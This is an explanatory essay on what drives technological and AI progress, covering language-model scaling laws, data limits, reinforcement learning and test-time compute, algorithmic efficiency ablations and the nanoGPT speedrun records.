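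Algorithms outside AI vary just as widely in how much they improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that better algorithms had contributed gains 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware, and that most of the improvements were incremental. But the six areas were selected for their good records of progress, so they may not be typical. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced more than 100 families of algorithms, each solving one type of problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform what people could use them for.

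Mathematicians have proved that no faster method exists for some of those families, so a lack of progress may mean that the first good algorithm was already close to the best possible. A smooth average across many algorithms can combine problems with huge gains and problems with none.

### Why trends reveal little about causes

These datasets show that steady improvement is common, at least among technologies with long records, and that gains of several orders of magnitude within a few decades are rare outside information technology. They don't record how many sources of improvement produced each trend. A straight line on a logarithmic plot could come from a hundred small improvements, a series of S-curves, or one large pool of possibilities that engineers search with growing effort.

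Even the role of effort is in dispute. When Magee and colleagues used patents instead of time to predict performance, the fit was very poor in nine of the 28 domains. Performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that long-term improvement doesn't depend on effort within the domain. But patent counts measure effort only roughly, and a domain can also benefit from research elsewhere, as solar firms did when they borrowed techniques from chipmakers.

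In a working paper with the same title, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) suggest that experience curves may work best for a single design made in one factory, and exponential trends for a technology that passes through many designs.

Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, studied 18 products, including cars, refrigerators and personal computers, and found that the underlying technologies kept improving as fast as before when adoption slowed. This is evidence against a simple link between sales growth and progress, since such a link might cause progress to slow once most buyers owned the product. The test is not decisive, because production can keep growing as people replace old products, and the same technology may have other uses.

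Patent data may help explain why some technologies improve faster than others. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, combined measures of how important a domain's patents are and how quickly other inventors build on them. The combined measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the domain's rate of improvement. Rapid use of new ideas may speed up improvement, but a fast-improving technology also attracts inventors, who then cite its latest patents.

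To separate the effect of production experience from that of time, researchers need cases where production changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. The Second World War provided some, because governments suddenly ordered huge numbers of weapons and vehicles. In a 2020 analysis cited by Singh and colleagues, Lafond and co-authors found that growing production experience and a time trend contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of military products. If the same split held for a technology today, its cost would keep falling at about half the usual rate after cumulative production stopped growing.

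## AI experiments that scale up inputs

AI researchers can separate the causes of progress by training hundreds of small language models and varying one input at a time. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, data or compute, as long as the other inputs were plentiful. Doubling the number of parameters cut loss by about 5%. When they increased model size or data but held the other fixed, the gains diminished.

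"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice and built very large models. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers gradually lower this rate during a run, but Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so models trained on less data still had a high learning rate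 when their loss was measured. As a result, short runs had higher loss than they would have had with a schedule of the right length. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

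### A formula with two inputs

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra loss from training on limited data.

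The constants they first published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the errors worse. The published constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected formula implies about 20:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

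The table applies it to a model with 1 billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens, and then increases the inputs.

| Change | Compute | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1× | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| Model 10× larger | 10× | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 |
| 10× more data | 10× | 0.357 | 0.153 | 2.328 |
| Model 100× larger | 100× | 0.072 | 0.356 | 2.245 |
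| Both 10× | 100× | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |

The first tenfold increase in model size cuts loss by 0.197, and the second by only 0.088. An infinitely large model trained on only 20 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.173, which is higher than the loss from increasing both model size and training data tenfold. The terms for model size and data add together in the loss, so whichever term stops shrinking limits further improvement.

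Growing both inputs avoids the bottleneck, but returns still diminish. Halving both terms takes about 7 times as many parameters and 7 times as much data, and therefore about 49 times as much compute. Halving them again takes another increase of about 49-fold in compute.

The constants are uncertain, partly because Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct 240 data points from the colours in a published chart. The floor, E, has a standard error of 0.03. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-tested the analysis under various changes and still concluded that model size and data should be kept in balance.

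The formula may oversimplify how the inputs interact. It implies that a larger model lowers loss by the same amount however much data it is trained on. In Kaplan and colleagues' version, a larger model helps more when there is more data. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula with this kind of interaction. On one large set of training runs, that formula cut the error in predicting the loss of larger models by about two-thirds, but it did little better at the most distant extrapolations.

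### Small falls in loss and large gains in ability

The corrected formula gives losses of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%. Yet on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher.

Long tasks can magnify small differences even more. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the model then has a 50% chance of completing a task of length

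H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

H, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error, is 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model can complete tasks ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named words from the list and asked the models to keep a running total of their numbers. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without first reasoning in writing. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

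Mistakes also made further mistakes more likely, which the formula doesn't account for. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. The best of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Whether returns diminish therefore depends partly on the measure. When errors are rare, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. But if error rates fell as slowly as the two terms in the scaling law, each doubling of task length would still take about 49 times as much compute.

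### Repeating the same text

If model size and data have to grow together, a shortage of text could limit the value of more compute. The simplest remedy is to train for more than one epoch, or pass through the data.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure what repetition is worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Their formula for the equivalent amount of fresh data is

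D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" (2023) estimates how much a language model gains from training repeatedly on the same data. Its formula for the equivalent amount of unique data is U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)), where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four epochs are equivalent to one epoch on 3.7 times as much unique data, and sixteen are equivalent to one on 10.5 times as much. More epochs can never raise this above about 16 times, so repetition can contribute at most about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

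Later experiments found a lower limit on how many times data can usefully be repeated. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh data. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about five epochs for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for those trained on 300.

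Too much repetition can also make a model worse by causing it to overfit, which means fitting the quirks of its training text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can't represent this. Chai and Xiong predict that, with half a billion unique tokens, loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, more compute raises loss, whether it is used for a larger model or more epochs. Most of their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact numbers may not apply to commercial models.

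That limit depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. With the usual method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual level. Larger models then did better than smaller ones, with loss falling towards an estimated floor of 3.43 as model size increased.

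Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the floor to 3.34, and adjusting the settings for this purpose lowered it to 3.27. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need about 5 times as much data to match their best combination of these changes. Users wouldn't have to run many models at once, because a single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

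Each method in these experiments had a performance limit, and changing the method raised it. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more data, but their experiments used less than a ten-thousandth as much text as large commercial models are trained on.

### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2022, revised 2024) estimates that the web pages indexed by search engines contain about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Assuming that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to use and that developers can repeat it a few times, the paper estimates that the stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. This figure already includes repetition, so multiplying it by the gains from extra epochs would count the repetition twice.

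The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion tokens in about four years. Villalobos and colleagues give a median date of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, around 100 times as much as the largest run that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026. But developers often use far more tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more tokens takes less compute to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, training would use up the same text with a tenth of the compute.

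Other kinds of data could extend the supply. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks involving only ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images and video are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion text tokens, but it is unclear how much these would help a model with language.

### Text written by models

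Developers can also have one model write training text for another. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. When a third of the text was web pages rewritten by a model, training at large data budgets reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone.

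Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on ordinary web text, and training on newly generated textbooks alone was worse. Synthetic text was therefore most useful when mixed with human text. Using a more capable model to write the synthetic text didn't reliably help. Text from models with about 8 billion parameters worked as well as text from larger ones.

The speed-up may overstate what synthetic text would add to a modern training set. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, and in one of their methods a model rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia. Some of the gain may therefore come from cleaning up poor text, which developers can also do by filtering. A high proportion of synthetic text also worked less well for larger models.

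### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pretraining, the initial training on text. In RL, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time measuring how the results grow with compute. They describe the share of problems solved by an S-curve:

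score = S + (M − S)/(1 + (K/C)^b)

S is the starting score, M is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, and K is the compute that brings half of the possible gain. The exponent b determines how steep the curve is. If b is 1, it takes 9 times K to get 90% of the gain and 99 times K to get 99%.

In the study's largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results at 100,000. Many changes to the training method helped a model approach its performance ceiling faster without raising the ceiling much, but a few did raise it. For example, calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. This change reduced small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model, and RL is sensitive to those differences. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, so gains from pretraining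 can increase what RL can add.

Companies often describe their own results as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. Microsoft AI (2026) reports log-linear gains over thousands of training steps for MAI-Thinking-1, and Meta reports them for Muse Spark. The middle of an S-curve is also nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, so these results don't show that the ceiling is far away. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a log-linear curve or an S-curve predicts later progress depends on the training problems and the test.

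Researchers tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL on mathematics. On many mathematics tests, RL raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a harder task called BoxNet, one model's first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% after RL, and its success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

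RL can therefore widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve. When it mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, those abilities have to come from pretraining, and the gains from RL will run out unless the underlying model improves.

### Longer reasoning

RL also teaches models to reason at length before they answer, so developers can improve answers by using more compute for each one. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the returns from this extra compute with the returns from RL training, using charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

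On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute to answer raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. At these rates, each 10-point gain takes about 2.2 times as much compute to answer or 4.6 times as much compute for RL.

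Ord argues that reinforcement learning (RL) seemed cheap to scale only because spending on it was so low at first. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In July 2025, xAI suggested that it had spent as much on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

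Ord therefore expected most later gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning, and steady progress to require exponentially more tokens. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of generating these tokens recurs with every answer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning is often a more efficient way to improve results than more RL, but disputes how long the costs will last. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months.

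Epoch AI also considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its original charts, and the slopes are based on only a few points. Better RL methods can make performance rise much faster with compute. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, each tenfold increase in compute improved performance more than twice as much with the best method as with a common older one, though these experiments used far less compute than OpenAI's.

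The two positions are compatible. Ord describes the returns from spending more on a given model, while Epoch AI describes how improvements to models, software and chips raise the score at every level of spending. On a test with the slope that Ord measured, a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in cost would raise the score by 21 to 30 points a year at constant spending. Progress continues at that rate only if such improvements continue. The fall in cost may be overstated, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on standard tests than in ordinary use.

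### GPT-4.5 and the return to pretraining

RL and longer reasoning became the main sources of progress just as pretraining seemed to falter. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that about 18 months of progress therefore came from later stages of training.

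This could mean that gains from pretraining were shrinking and RL became the main source of improvement. Or pretraining may have worked as well as before, but RL improved models more per dollar.

The scaling law shows why a disappointing model like GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that more pretraining had stopped improving models. Earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, an increase that cuts the loss above the floor by 56% in the worked example. If GPT-4.5 used only about 10 times as much as GPT-4, the formula predicts a cut of about a third, even with returns exactly on trend.

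A larger jump in training compute was hardly practical at the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run with 100 times the compute of GPT-4 would have needed about 800,000 chips for months. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. RL offered similar gains for a small fraction of the cost.

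If companies favoured RL only because it was cheaper, we would expect them to have returned to pretraining as RL became expensive and new data centres opened. The publication Transformer reported in late 2025 that the cost advantage of training after pretraining was already shrinking, and researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis has since reported that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, and according to OpenAI's figures, loss began to fall steeply again in 2026.

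That recovery is good evidence that pretraining had not reached its ceiling in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the returns from compute alone, because methods improved at the same time. Meta says its new pretraining method matches the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick model with less than a tenth of the compute.

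## AI experiments that swap algorithms and data

Researchers measure the value of more compute or text by comparing training runs of different sizes. They measure the value of a better method by training models that differ only in that method and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this for improvements made to language models between 2012 and 2023.

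### Removing one improvement at a time

They started from a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Transformers are the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. They swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model that always narrowed the next token to 200 equally likely candidates would have about this loss. They chose this easy target so that every version could reach it.

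| Modern component | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Simpler normalisation formula | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05× |

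Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range. The optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, and position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens. None of these changes doubled efficiency.

Moving from a pre-2017 network to the modern Transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold at this scale. Three other improvements were hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough estimates from the literature: about 3-fold from better datasets, 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs (which run only part of the network on each token), and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the four gains come to about 76-fold in eleven years.

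### Why the gains overlap

Putting back four old components at once (activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule) raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from multiplying their separate effects. For the whole step from the older network, the measured gain was a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

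Removing changes one at a time can overstate their combined gain. Suppose two changes double efficiency together but do nothing alone. Removing either one halves efficiency, so each appears to double it. Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of 4 instead of 2, because both tests count the same benefit. Separate tests can also understate the total. If two changes fix the same fault, removing one has almost no effect because the other still works.

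The results point to the first kind of interaction. Gundlach and colleagues compare it to putting a Ford Model T's engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the Model T because the other parts wouldn't suit it. A real example is the optimiser Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, which makes Transformers more efficient, but most of the best networks of the previous generation used other optimisers.

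Nearly all of the overlap seems to lie among the four small changes. The product of their gains is too high by a factor of 2.7, and so is the product for the whole step. This is expected because gains measured one after another always multiply to the total, and the move to the early Transformer came before the four changes.

The size of the overlap is uncertain. The gain of 1.33 comes from smooth curves fitted to many training runs. Individual training curves give a gain of 2.7 for the same four changes, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

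This kind of overlap also makes improvements harder to find, as links between components do in the search models. A new optimiser that looks useless in an old design may be valuable in a new one, and a researcher who tests one change at a time will miss its value.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes to see whether the gains depend on compute. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) were the leading language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can look back directly at any earlier token in its input.

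For each design, they fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is the assumed floor. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss above the floor by 14% for an LSTM and by 19% for a modern Transformer.

Because of that modest difference, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is therefore proportional to C^0.39, and it grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain from the algorithms of 2012 to 2023 is 7.9-fold at about 10^15 FLOP and around 20-fold at 10^16, both less than chips improved over a similar period. It reaches about 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute that Gundlach and colleagues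 use to represent 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Product | about 3,360× | 100% |

The second row shows the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues'. At this compute, the older advice leads to a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on only 43 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 10 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens. The gain from rebalancing also grows with scale, because under the older advice too little of each increase in compute goes to data.

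Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law rather than measuring it directly. They used the law's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants give about 2.4. The total would stay the same, because the team measured Transformers with balanced data and then used the formula to work out how much worse they would have done under the old advice. The correction would only attribute more of the gain to the Transformer and less to rebalancing.

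### Extrapolating from small runs

The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest run used roughly 10^17 FLOP. The estimate for 2023 therefore extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the total gain over that distance. If the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. The paper's first version, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930, about twice the revised figure.

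Even a small difference in exponents can make the label "scale-independent" inaccurate. Gundlach and colleagues apply it to the changes behind the factor of 2.6, but the exponents of the 2017-style and modern Transformers are 0.089 and 0.093, and that difference doubles the gain over seven orders of magnitude.

The fitted lines match the data closely, so the greater risk is that the LSTMs were badly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little on how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might give LSTMs a steeper curve. The team did try some obvious alternatives. Adding a second layer made LSTMs worse at every size. Dropout, a once-standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, made them worse at the only size where the team compared LSTMs with and without it.

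The ranking of the sources is more robust than the total. The move to Transformers and the rebalancing together accounted for more than half of the gain on a log scale throughout the 25% test, so their majority share is better supported than the exact figure of 88%.

These experiments may also have missed some gains. An estimate based on published models put progress over the same period at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this could come from better data, better tokenisation, errors in the exponents, or many small innovations that they did not test. If those small innovations accounted for all of it, small changes would make up much more than 12% of the total.

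### Progress depends on the baseline

When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which old algorithm researchers compare new models with. Suppose that a developer trains the same modern design three times, with ten times as much compute each time. The design is a mixture-of-experts Transformer, and it is twice as efficient as a dense Transformer (one that runs the whole network on every token) at every scale. The fitted curves then imply roughly these gains:

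| Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 6,700× | 2× |
| 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 16,000× | 2× |
| 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 39,000× | 2× |

The developer has invented nothing between the first run and the last, but efficiency measured against LSTMs has risen almost sixfold. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if compute grows as it has for frontier models, the same designs show algorithmic progress of 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and none when measured against dense Transformers. The fitted exponents imply the 63% rate if compute grows about 3.5-fold a year.

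Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. An LSTM would need vastly more compute to match a large modern model. But no developer today is choosing between a Transformer and an LSTM, so the growing gap doesn't mean that next year's methods will be better than this year's. An estimate of "algorithmic progress" that starts from an old baseline partly measures growth in compute, so the estimated progress would slow if compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding new methods at the same rate.

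Developers of different sizes have therefore seen different rates of progress. A university group that trains models with 10^16 FLOP gained about 20-fold from eleven years of better algorithms, while a company at the frontier may have seen a gain of thousands-fold.

### Better data against better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on text from the same collection, so their results include no gains from better data. Patel and Han varied both algorithms and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (a network design with its training settings) and one public dataset. They trained models with combinations of the seven recipes and seven datasets, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

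The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger web crawl, and its makers trained a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

A model's loss depends on the text used to test it, so Patel and Han couldn't fairly compare losses across datasets. Instead, they scored the models on ten relatively easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They used these scores to calculate the 12.0-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes, both at 10^19 FLOP.

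The 3.7 figure leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. It also excludes much of what model researchers were trying to do. Many innovations since 2019 keep very large runs from breaking down or make them fit into a chip's memory, and these have little value in a run of 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research may have been to make larger amounts of compute usable.

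The 12.0 may be too high for large models. Junk in the training text does a lot of harm to a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can still learn from the rest of the text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who needs trillions of tokens would have to repeat it many times.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a deliberately varied dataset that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that much of its content doesn't help with general multiple-choice questions in English. Newer datasets may do well partly because their makers selected text that resembles such questions.

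Other comparisons mostly give smaller gains from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues (2024) that used 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most older web datasets in it were within a factor of three of one another, although Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Gundlach's team also discusses attempts to recreate GPT-2 in a post, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*. The engineer Andrej Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on one test with under 10 billion tokens of filtered text, while the original was probably trained on about 100 billion. But OpenAI seems to have repeated a small dataset many times, and much of the tenfold saving may come from avoiding that. The team guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, was worth a factor of 2 to 4.

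### The gap between separate and joint gains

Patel and Han call the gains from data and recipes mostly independent. If they were, the two would multiply to about 44-fold over the six years. But Patel and Han also measured the joint gain from using the newest recipe with the newest dataset at 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over the same period.

The gap remains even at the edges of the error bars. The joint gain is about 20-fold at the top of its one-standard-deviation range, while the separate gains multiply to about 26-fold at the bottom of theirs. Once a developer has the newest data, the newest recipe adds a factor of about 1.25, compared with 3.7 on its own. If the recipe comes first, the data adds a factor of about 4, compared with 12 on its own.

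Patel and Han base their claim of independence on a different statistic. Across the 49 combinations, a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each dataset explains 88% of the variance in test scores. That figure can be high even when gains overlap a lot. Suppose the old recipe with old data scores 0, new data alone raises the score to 10, a new recipe alone raises it to 5, and both together raise it to 12. The new recipe adds 5 points with old data but only 2 with new data. An additive formula still explains 97% of the variance in these four scores, because most of the variation comes from whether the data is old or new.

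Scores also don't convert to compute at a fixed rate. A 10-point lead is equivalent to a tenfold compute saving if cutting compute tenfold lowers a model's score by 10 points, but only about a threefold saving if it lowers the score by 20. If the newest combinations lose points faster as compute shrinks, their gains in points can add up without the equivalent compute savings multiplying.

Scale dependence could also contribute. With better data, a model needs less compute to reach the old level of performance, and a new recipe may help less at that smaller scale. But that compute is still about a quarter of what the new recipe needs with old data. For the gain to fall from 3.7 to 1.25 over a roughly fourfold difference in compute, it would have to depend on scale far more strongly than the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs does.

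Some of the gap is probably noise. Patel and Han trained only one model for each of the 49 combinations. They also tuned few settings, so they expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars. One newer recipe did worse than GPT-2 at 10^19 FLOP.

The most likely explanation seems to be a real overlap combined with noise. In both sets of experiments, multiplying the separate gains overstates the joint gain roughly threefold. Estimating total progress by adding up published gains from many papers is likely to produce a similar error, and probably a larger one when the list of gains is longer.

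### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun provides a much longer record of small improvements. Entrants compete to train a model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The text is fixed, and the starting model was the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Each new record builds on the code of the previous one, so multiplying the gains gives the exact total speedup, without double-counting improvements that overlap.

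The time fell about 400-fold, from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 6.7 seconds in October 2026. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025, so the gain can be divided into stages.

| Stage | Training time | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight months | 45 minutes to 214 seconds | 12.6× | 42% |
| Next 74 records | 214 to 67.6 seconds | 3.2× | 19% |
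| One record that combined several changes | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 1.7× | 9% |
| N-gram hints | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 6.0× | 30% |

The first three stages look like a clear case of many sources with diminishing returns. The 16 or so records of the first stage cut the time by an average of about 14% each. The next 74 averaged about 1.5%, and none cut it by more than 8.1%. They changed almost every part of the process, including the optimiser, the attention mechanism, the number formats, the batch size and the version of the underlying software. The time saved per record is a rough measure of returns, though, because entrants decide how many changes to bundle into a record, and nobody counted the hours they spent.

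According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record also stalled near three minutes from January to July 2025, after contestants had applied a long list of optimisations. It then fell by 20% in three months. It has since become about 27 times faster, though an observer in June 2025 could easily have concluded that the contest was close to its limit.

The largest single gain came from using the computers' ordinary processors, which earlier entrants had left mostly idle during training. Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. For a given run of tokens, called an n-gram, the table lists the tokens that most often came next. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the time by more than all the other records since January 2025 combined.

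It works because text repeats. For example, the test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record-setting model. But most of the benefit comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

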